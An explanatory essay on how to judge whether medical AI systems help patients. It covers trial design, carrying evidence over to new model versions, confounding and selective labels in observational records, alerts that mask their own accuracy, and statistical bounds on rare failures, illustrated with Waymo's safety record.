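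Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths and seriously harms one patient in 100. Treating 100 ordinary cases with a 20% risk of death prevents five deaths on average. If a new test finds milder cases with a 2% risk, treating 100 of them prevents only half a death on average and still seriously harms one person. The treatment prevents the same share of deaths, but the benefit may no longer justify the harm. In *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues raise this concern about newer scans for blood clots in the lungs, which may find milder disease than older scans did.

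The extra cancers in the German study were mostly milder. There was about one per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells remain inside the milk ducts and may never spread. Detection of this condition rose by 68%, and detection of the least aggressive grade of invasive cancer rose by 30%. Detection of the most aggressive grade fell by 29%, although the confidence interval only just excludes no change. Trials of treatment for ordinary breast cancers therefore cannot show that finding these extra cancers helps women.

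The Swedish trial gives more reason for hope. According to Nordic Life Science's *AI*, the extra cancers it detected were mainly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Treating some of these early may prevent later deaths, but *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* finds no direct evidence yet that AI in screening improves survival.

When the value of treating the extra cases is uncertain, Staub and colleagues recommend trials of treatment in those patients alone. Such a trial could be much smaller than a screening trial because it would include only patients whose care is in doubt. The Swedish screening trial included more than 100,000 women, but screening found only about 75 more cancers in one group than in the other. A treatment trial could instead compare surgery with careful monitoring in women whose low-risk cancers only the AI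 had found.

Others think it is too risky to substitute accuracy for outcomes. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, warn that people may be seriously misled if they assume good studies have shown a test to be accurate, safe and effective. All seven agencies whose guidance appears in *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* prefer studies that follow patients from the test to their health outcomes. Since such trials are rarely available, the rule of Lord, Irwig and Simes is most useful for deciding which tests can do without one. An AI system that replaces a reader and finds the same cancers is a much better candidate for doing without a trial than one that finds new kinds of cancer.

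### Designing a trial of advice

Genin and Grote assume that randomised trials are the best way to estimate an average effect. They ask how to run one when the treatment is advice, which depends on who receives it.

Randomly assigning clinicians can easily produce unbalanced groups in a small trial. If three senior and three junior doctors are split into equal groups, there is a one in ten chance that all three seniors will be in the same group. Genin and Grote would rather assign patients to doctors first and then decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor gets AI advice. Each doctor then serves as her own comparison. But she may apply what she learned from the AI to patients in the control group, which would make the AI look less useful. Assigning clinicians, as the Kenyan trial did, reduces that problem but requires many more clinicians.

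How doctors respond to an AI's advice depends on their experience. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that Genin and Grote describe, less experienced doctors benefited considerably overall, and often accepted the AI's contrary opinion even when they had been very confident. Experienced doctors gained little, and did worse with the AI in cases where they had been confident without it. A trial with mostly junior doctors could therefore greatly overestimate the AI's benefit in a hospital staffed by specialists.

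Blinding, or keeping people from knowing which group they are in, is difficult because doctors can see whether they are getting advice. A doctor who knows she has no AI may work harder to beat it, while one who dislikes the AI may ignore good suggestions. In a colonoscopy trial, Wang and colleagues tried to solve this with a sham AI that marked bubbles, faeces and other harmless features. An observing doctor pointed out the real or sham alerts with a laser. Genin and Grote object that this compared AI assistance with deliberate distraction, which would exaggerate the benefit and might put patients at risk.

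One proposed design compares the AI with a human assistant by having a hidden person produce the alerts for some patients, so that the doctor cannot tell whether an alert comes from a person or a machine. To learn whether either is better than no help, the trial would need a third group without alerts. A hospital choosing between an AI system and another member of staff needs the comparison with a human assistant, while one that can afford only the AI needs the comparison with no alerts. Neither comparison requires testing the AI alone against an unaided doctor, which was the usual design in early studies.

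The way doctors use a tool also changes during a trial. In the first weeks they may concentrate harder because the tool is new, or use it badly because they don't yet know its weaknesses. Later they may ignore it or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for more than a few weeks and tracking how the effect changes. They also want researchers to study what doctors did differently, since this helps explain why a system worked. But a longer trial also means that the system is older when the results come out.

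### Passing a result to a new version

The Swedish breast-screening trial used Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Its results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last women entered the trial. *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests* notes that diagnostic technology has often changed by the time a trial is complete. Developers of LLMs release new versions even more often.

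Even the same version can behave differently in another setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system performed well on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. When the researchers ran it on new scans at 12 sites, its outputs had shifted enough that they needed to reset the threshold for flagging a scan. Resetting the threshold changes which women the system flags. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that performance also varies with the make of the scanner.

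Drug regulation offers one model for applying evidence from a tested product to an untested one. A company can get a generic drug approved without repeating the original outcome trials. The generic must have the same active ingredient, and the company usually shows in a small study of volunteers that the body absorbs it in much the same way as the original. The standard test compares the two products on total absorption and peak blood concentration. For each measure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must lie between 80% and 125%. European regulators narrow the range to 90% to 111% for some drugs where small differences can be dangerous.

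This works because the same molecule, reaching the blood at the same rate and in the same amount, should have the same effects whoever made it. A benchmark score does not give the same assurance about an AI system. Suppose an old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and its successor in 920. The successor may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 new ones. Clinicians who had learned when to doubt the old version could miss those 40.

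A closer equivalent is to run both versions on the same cases and count how often their outputs would lead to different care. The Taiwanese alert flagged about 100 of every 1,000 hospital patients and saved about seven of them. Suppose a successor flags 80 of those 100 and nobody else. If the 20 it drops are typical, the benefit falls from 7 lives per 1,000 patients to 5.6. If they include everyone the alert was saving, the benefit disappears. Doctors could examine the 20 records to judge which is more likely. Where the versions agree, the trial's result should carry over as long as staff respond to the alert in the same way.

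This comparison is harder for an LLM, because two versions will rarely word their advice identically. Reviewers would have to judge which differences could change a clinician's plan. A small randomised study could then test whether clinicians make different decisions depending on which version they use. If they do, or if the newer version handles new kinds of cases, the old trial is weak evidence about the newer version, which may need its own outcome trial.

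Developers should also compare each new version with the version tested in the trial, just as generic manufacturers compare their products with the original drug. If each update could be two percentage points less accurate than the one before, the fifth could be ten points less accurate than the system that helped patients.

Disappointing results may not carry over to newer models either. The reason a trial failed is often the best guide to whether a better model would succeed. A newer LLM might help more patients in Kenya if the older model's advice was the problem, but not if most of their illnesses would have improved anyway. In England, a more accurate AI system would probably not have shortened the wait for scans and appointments.

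Another approach is to keep the trial running. In a platform trial, researchers test several treatments against a shared control group, dropping those that fail and adding new ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested Covid-19 treatments this way and found within about three months that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. A platform trial of an AI system could add each new version as it became available. It would have to compare patients treated during the same period, because illnesses and ordinary care also change over time.

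The number of patients limits what a continuous trial could find. It would need about 22,000 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1.5%. Penda's clinics could reach that number in about three weeks if they randomised every visit. But distinguishing a version with a 1.5% failure rate from one with a 1.4% rate would take about 450,000 visits, or more than a year, and both versions might be obsolete by then. The trial would therefore be more useful for checking whether using the latest version still beats ordinary care than for ranking similar versions. The clinics would also have to keep treating some patients without the AI, which becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit grows.

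## Records of systems already in use

Hospitals and clinics use many AI systems that no trial has tested on patient outcomes, but staff still record what happens to patients. These records can cover far more people than a trial can enrol, including patients whom a trial would have excluded. They describe routine care and can continue for years. A clinic's files might eventually reveal effects that the 14-day Kenyan trial of AI Consult was too short to detect. The main drawback is confounding, because access to the AI is not assigned at random.

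### Alerts that call a rapid response team

A rapid response team is made up of critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards when they seem to be getting worse. In 2026 Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in NEJM AI of alerts that call such a team automatically. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals. Software called the Epic Deterioration Index scores each patient every 15 minutes using vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. When a score passes 60 out of 100, team members get a message on their phones. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the system sends no message about patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who triggered a rapid response or sepsis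 alert in the previous six hours.

The researchers compared high-risk patients before and after the hospitals introduced the alerts. The share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. After the researchers adjusted for differences in patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

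The unadjusted figures imply a 24% fall in the odds, so the later patients were probably already at somewhat lower risk. An 18% fall from the original death rate would mean about 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, rather than the 45 implied by the unadjusted figures. That would still be a large benefit, and it is plausible because the Taiwanese trial found about 70 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with high-risk ECGs.

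It is less clear that the extra team visits caused the fall in deaths. About 122 more stays per 1,000 included a rapid response call. If those calls accounted for the whole fall, more than one in four of them prevented a death, which is hard to believe unless the patients were in unusual danger. The alerts may also have brought the team earlier to patients it would have visited anyway, or something else may have reduced deaths at the same time.

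Several things could explain the benefit. RWJBarnabas Health attributes it to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic messages to the team. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm." A hospital that bought only the software should therefore expect a smaller benefit. The group was also installing a new record system while it introduced the alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reported in 2024 that the alerts began at one hospital in May 2023, spread to three more later that year and went live everywhere in March 2024, while the record system was due to be complete in October 2024.

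More complete records could lower the death rate among high-risk patients without saving anyone. Suppose 231 of the 1,000 patients who score above 60 die. If nurses start recording vital signs more fully, another 300 patients, 4% of whom die, might score above 60. The death rate among high-risk patients would then fall from 23.1% to 18.7%, even though the same people died. Adjusting for risk would remove some of this distortion, but perhaps not all. Deaths in hospital would also fall if more dying patients moved to hospices, or if illness became milder for reasons unrelated to the alerts.

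Careful design can exclude some of these explanations. *Assessing the Impact of a Rapid Response Team on Code Blue Incidents* studied a hospital in Kerala, India, that introduced a rapid response team without AI. It compared November to April with the same months a year later, leaving out the four months in which staff were learning the new system. Comparing the same months accounts for seasonal differences but not for lasting changes. The staggered start in New Jersey allows a better check. If deaths fell at each hospital when its own alerts began, and not at hospitals still waiting for them, a national trend would be an unlikely cause, though staff training that began on the same day as the alerts could still explain the fall.

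Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold gives stronger evidence still. A patient who scores 61 is hardly sicker than one who scores 59, so if outcomes change sharply between them, the alert is the most likely reason. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method to study the same Epic score in 9,938 patients at one academic centre. The alert programme was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in a combined measure of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests. This is evidence that alerts can help, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. The study also counted rapid response calls as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey alerts were meant to increase them, so the two results do not directly confirm each other.

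Earlier research gives some reason for caution. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, a summary of existing reviews, finds that such scores are moderately good at identifying patients who will deteriorate, but that evidence that they benefit patients is limited and inconsistent. The New Jersey study is still a good reason for a similar hospital to try the whole programme. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer, told Becker's in 2024, before the results had been peer reviewed, "I don't see us ever going back," so a randomised comparison is no longer likely in New Jersey itself.

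### When a decision hides the outcome

The New Jersey researchers could find out whether each patient left hospital alive, but many other records show the outcome only if somebody made a particular decision. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that named this problem, illustrates it with bail. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for his trial. The court can learn whether he would reoffend or miss his hearing only if she releases him. If she jails him, there is no outcome against which to score an algorithm's advice to release him.

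A simple but possibly unreliable solution is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In the invented example below, a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants. The algorithm would also release 700, but not all the same people.

| Algorithm's advice | Judge's decision | Defendants | Reoffend under the judge | Estimated to reoffend under the algorithm | Would really reoffend under the algorithm |
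|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Released | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Release | Jailed | 200 | 0 | 20 | 70 |
| Jail | Released | 200 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Jail | Jailed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 1,000 | 110 | 70 | 120 |

Following the algorithm would increase reoffending by 9%, although the estimate shows a 36% cut. The estimate is wrong about the 200 people whom the judge jailed despite their reassuring records. It assumes that 10% of them would reoffend, like the people she released, but the true figure is 35%. She may have heard in court that some of them had threatened a witness.

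*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses differences between judges to reduce the problem that no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Courts often assign cases almost at random, so different judges should see similar defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 800 of another 1,000. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 900 and hypothetically jail the 100 the algorithm rates riskiest. They can then compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the strict judge released, because the court knows what all of them did.

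If 120 of the 900 defendants released by a lenient judge reoffended, and the algorithm would have jailed 100 of the 900, including 50 who reoffended, then 70 reoffenders remain among the other 800. If 100 of the 800 defendants released by a strict judge reoffended, the algorithm chose better than he did whom to jail. The comparison uses only defendants who were released, so it doesn't require guessing what anyone who stayed in jail would have done.

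In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. Using differences between judges makes these estimates much more credible than a simple comparison of records would. But they describe what would happen if courts followed the algorithm, and only trials with real judges can test that.

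The method also assumes that cases are assigned to judges almost at random, at least among cases in the same court and period. It assumes too that judges affect reoffending only through the decision to release, which would be false if lenient judges also imposed easier conditions. The comparison works only for policies stricter than the lenient judge's own. If an algorithm would release people whom even lenient judges jail, researchers have to guess whether those people would have reoffended.

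*Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2025) shows how little the records may reveal about such people. It uses bail data from New York City to examine what would happen if the strictest 90% of judges had to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Random assignment of cases to judges did not by itself limit how many of the newly released defendants would offend, because the strict judges might choose only people whom no judge had been willing to release. Getting a useful range required assuming a limit on how often judges disagree about whom to release, based on data from panels of judges who ruled on the same cases.

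Many studies also assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in how much risk they accept. Statistical tests often reject this assumption. Kolesár and colleagues did not need it to estimate a range of outcomes for a policy of releasing everybody. Their range suggests that the people judges now jail would offend more often than those they release, so judges are at least partly succeeding in identifying risk.

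A medical decision can make it impossible to know how a patient would otherwise have fared. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or they had another fatal problem. If developers label all these patients as unable to recover, a model will largely learn to predict when doctors stop treatment. It may then predict a poor outcome for a new patient, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient's death will seem to confirm the prediction.

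For patients whose outcomes were unknown, Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts per patient. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give very different probabilities for the others. The experts may be wrong, but a hospital that checked only the known outcomes would miss the models' disagreement about the patients for whom a prediction matters most.

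Retraining can worsen the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple mathematical example in which a model accepts only one kind of case, and every accepted case turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, because the data no longer contain any cases that could correct it.

### Scoring a treatment policy on past records

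Researchers can also use past records to estimate how well an AI system's treatment advice would work, but each patient's outcome is known only for the treatment she received. Advice from the sepsis AI system in the experiment with American critical care physicians had looked better than doctors' own decisions on this kind of evidence.

Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, explain the reasoning for patients with heart failure and kidney injury, whose doctors must decide how much diuretic to give. A policy, π, is a rule that chooses a treatment from the information in a patient's record, X. Its value is the average outcome, Y, if every patient received the treatment that the rule chose:

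V(π) = E[Y(π(X))].

One way to estimate this is to use only patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. Some kinds of patients will be underrepresented in that group, so each patient gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability that a patient with the same record would receive that treatment.

Suppose an AI system would hold back extra fluid from all 1,000 patients in a set of sepsis records. Of the 800 with moderately low blood pressure, doctors held it back from 400, and 40 of those died. Of the 200 with very low blood pressure, doctors held it back from 40, and 12 of those died. To represent all 1,000 patients, each of the 400 in the first group counts as two and each of the 40 in the second group counts as five. The estimate for the AI's policy is therefore 40 × 2 + 12 × 5, or 140 deaths. 180 of the patients actually died, so the policy seems to save 40 lives.

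This is correct if blood pressure was the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances of survival. But doctors may have held back fluid from patients who were alert and had warm hands, signs the records do not mention. If extra fluid made no difference to anybody, 180 people would also have died under the AI's policy, and the difference of 40 lives would reflect the doctors' skill at recognising who was recovering.

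Gutman and colleagues point out that no test of the data can establish whether an unrecorded factor affected both treatment and outcome, and that the resulting error can persist however many patients the data include. Researchers can only ask how strong such a factor would have to be to change the result. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) allows for such a factor when evaluating bail advice, because judges probably use information that the court's data omit. In the sepsis example, the benefit disappears if patients who received fluid already had a higher risk of death: 16% instead of 10% in the group with moderately low blood pressure, and 40% instead of 30% in the other. An experienced nurse could easily notice differences that large at the bedside.

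Gutman and colleagues say a system should make no recommendation when the plausible effects of a treatment include both benefit and harm. They also advise using the method for a single decision at a clear point in time, with few options. Sepsis treatment is a harder case because doctors keep adjusting fluids and vasopressors. If doctors agreed with the AI half the time at each of ten adjustments, independently, only about one patient in 1,000 would have received the AI's whole plan, so the estimate would depend on very few people. A good score on past records is a reason to test a treatment policy in a trial, but it is not enough to justify using the policy to treat patients.

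### Warnings that prevent what they predict

An effective warning system looks less accurate in its records than it is. If an alert prompts a nurse to help a patient in time, the patient stays well and the alert looks like a false alarm.

Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 patients. If staff did nothing, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff act on the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 cases among flagged patients.

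| | Nobody responds to the alerts | Staff prevent 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 60 | 90 |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 50% |

The system looks much less accurate in the second column, even though the number of patients who deteriorate has fallen from 50 to 20. A hospital that judged the system by these percentages might switch it off, while a system that staff ignored would keep its good record without helping any patients. If developers retrained the system on the new records, it could learn that patients like the 30 who no longer deteriorated are safe, and stop flagging them.

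Records can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If a hospital counts a rapid response call as evidence of deterioration, every alert that leads to a call will appear correct, even when the patient was fine.

The simplest remedy is to run the system silently before launch, recording its alerts without showing them to staff. This gives a fair measure of accuracy, but the measure becomes less useful as patients, care and software change. A hospital can keep it current by withholding some alerts after launch. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients on four units in New York. Staff received alerts about one group, while the system generated alerts about the other without sending them. The unsent alerts can show how often flagged patients deteriorate under ordinary care. Because the study did not assign patients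 at random, a difference in outcomes between the groups could have causes other than the alerts.

Withholding alerts at random would solve that problem, but patients could die as a result. If the New Jersey alerts prevent 33 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, withholding them from 300 such patients would lead to about ten more deaths. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, where the benefit is least certain, but it would then learn little about the sickest patients. It could also send every alert and compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it.

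Hospitals that reject both options can still track how many patients deteriorate in total, including those the system never flagged. In the example, the improvement is visible in that total but not in the accuracy figures. The total has the same weakness as any before-and-after comparison, but it is a better guide than the share of alerts that look correct.

### Problems that appear only in use

Evaluators can use records to determine, without a comparison group, how often a system sends alerts, how quickly anyone responds, and whether it stops working when a laboratory changes the format of its results. They can also determine whether it performs worse in one hospital than in another.

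Part of that difference may come from the hospitals rather than the software. Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, 47% of its alerts will be correct. In a hospital where 2% have sepsis, only 14% will be correct, and staff may reasonably start to ignore them. Different testing habits can also make the alert itself less accurate.

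Many American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis alert when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients' records. They reported in 2021 that it missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis and was much worse at distinguishing them from other patients than Epic's own figures had indicated. The researchers did not need a randomised trial because they were testing only the alert's accuracy.

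Becker's reports that before RWJBarnabas Health launched its deterioration alerts, a committee at the first hospital checked how often they fired and for which patients, and adjusted them because they were too sensitive. RWJBarnabas then tried the alerts at three hospitals whose rapid response teams had different members before using them everywhere.

Comparing several systems on the same patients can help a hospital choose between them. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores, three of them proprietary AI systems, using records from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. Such a comparison is fairest if staff weren't using any of the scores at the time. If they were acting on one, the cases it helped prevent would count against it and, to a lesser extent, against any other score that flagged the same patients.

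Accuracy may fall after launch because the system is failing, or because staff act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicted. The second cause is impossible during silent running, when staff cannot see the alerts. If a system misses most septic patients during silent running, the hospital has good reason not to rely on it there, whatever a trial found elsewhere.

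## Evidence about rare and severe failures

Silent running can quickly expose an alert that misses most septic patients, because hospitals see sepsis every day. It reveals much less about an error that kills one patient in 10,000. A hospital could use a system for years without such a death, and staff might take this as proof of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the system has handled.

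### The rule of three

Suppose each recommendation has the same probability, p, of causing a death, and the result in one case has no bearing on the next. The probability that n recommendations pass without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

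p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. They warned surgeons reporting such results that the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

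After 10,000 AI recommendations without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on the death rate is about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no deaths in that many recommendations. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 recommendations without a death, or about 47,000 with one death. In Utah's prescription pilot, finding no errors in all 1,250 patients subject to physician review would show only that the error rate was probably below 1 in 400.

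These figures also assume that somebody notices every death the system causes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a hospital learns of only half the deaths, the bound doubles, and the hospital needs 60,000 recommendations instead of 30,000 to bring it back down.

### Why 9,700 patients were too few

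A randomised trial has a harder task, because it has to tell two small rates apart. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group:

n = [ (z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))) ÷ (p₁ − p₂) ]².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups and p̄ is their average. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Because the difference between the rates is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many patients.

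Agweyu and colleagues designed the Kenyan trial of AI Consult to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The sample-size formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. But patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each adds less information than an unrelated patient would. To allow for this, the researchers used a "design effect" of 1.5, which raised the number of patients needed by half. They also expected to lose touch with 10% of patients, and they set a target of 9,000.

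Even with nearly 9,700 patients, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5%, roughly its best estimate of the benefit.

| Fall in treatment failures | Total patients if each is independent | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 4,600 | 7,000 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| 2% to 1.75% | 92,400 | 138,700 |

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, said that treatment failures "are just too rare in primary care" and that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The article does not give the size of that difference. His figure matches the last row of the table, so he may have meant a one-eighth fall in treatment failures. He may instead have meant hospital admissions and deaths, for which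 Agweyu and colleagues give a figure of more than 100,000 patients. Those outcomes affected about 0.4% of patients in the control group, and a trial of roughly 140,000 could detect a fall of a little over a quarter. Either way, the trial would have to be about 14 times as large.

If a death occurs once in 10,000 recommendations, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group to detect that an AI system had halved that rate.

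### Counting miles instead of patients

Self-driving cars raise the same problem, and they now have a far longer record than any medical AI system. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

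Showing that the cars are safer takes longer, unless they are very much safer. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ₁ is the cars' rate, the distance needed is

miles = λ₁ × [(z₁ + z₂) ÷ (λ₀ − λ₁)]².

Kalra and Paddock set z₁ to 1.645 because they were testing for a difference in one direction only. Cars that are 20% safer than people would need to drive 11 billion miles to show the difference, which would take the same fleet 518 years. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. The human rate may also change in the meantime. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling the cars. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

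A large improvement is much easier to confirm than a small one. If self-driving cars were 80% safer than human drivers, fewer than 600 million miles of driving would probably be enough.

### Waymo's record

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also estimates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, about 3 instead of about 58.

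The benefit varied by type of crash:

| Crashes causing any injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving one vehicle only | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Waymo counts crashes whoever was at fault, so the 88 rear-end crashes include any in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

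The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy streets have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars' advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

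Waymo did the analysis itself, but the crash reports are public and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Human drivers have serious crashes at about 20 times Waymo's rate, well above the tenfold threshold that Glasziou and colleagues set for effects that bias cannot easily explain. The result applies to the places and conditions where the cars have driven. None of the five areas has much snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

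Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars kill less often than human drivers do. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, and it does not report them separately. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but serious injuries are only a surrogate for deaths, and a rare software fault could cause unusually deadly crashes.

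### When one flaw affects every case

The rule of three requires independent cases and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Repeated use of one AI system can violate both conditions. Suppose a hospital's 30,000 failure-free recommendations covered only 300 kinds of patient, each seen 100 times, and the system always gave the same advice to patients of the same kind. The hospital would have run only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Real patients and systems vary more than this, so the effective number of tests will usually be between 300 and 30,000, but nobody can calculate it from the number of recommendations alone.

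The probability of failure also changes when the developer updates the software. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. The company says recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each to analyse. The combined record is good evidence about Waymo's development process, but weaker evidence about its latest release.

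Dependence also changes how bad a failure can be. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 1% chance of not knowing that two drugs are deadly together. About ten will not know, and more than 30 is extremely unlikely. If all 1,000 instead follow one AI system that has a 1% chance of the same gap, the average number of doctors who get it wrong is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. A patient who asks a second doctor has a good chance of escaping the first doctor's mistake, unless both doctors follow the same system, in which case the second will repeat it.

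Doctors can share errors too, as they did when they prescribed the drugs that the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found to increase deaths. Once someone discovers a flaw in software, a developer can correct every copy in a day, while doctors' habits can take years to change. Introducing each update at a few hospitals first would limit the damage from failures common enough to appear there.

### Evidence that does not depend on counting disasters

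A hospital that cannot wait for 30,000 clean cases can count near misses, errors that somebody caught in time. The reasoning is that

rate of severe harm = rate of dangerous errors × share that nobody stops × share of those that cause severe harm.

If a system recommends a dangerous renewal 50 times in 100,000 and pharmacists stop 49 of the 50, about one patient in 100,000 will receive a dangerous prescription. The hospital can count the dangerous recommendations within months. It is harder to know how many are stopped and how many reach patients, and pharmacists may stop a smaller share as they come to trust the system.

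Waymo's figures show how far wrong such a prediction can be. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 was serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious or fatal ones, but there were only about three. The prediction was too pessimistic here, but it could just as easily be too optimistic for a system that seldom makes small mistakes and occasionally makes a catastrophic one, because its worst failures may have different causes from its near misses.

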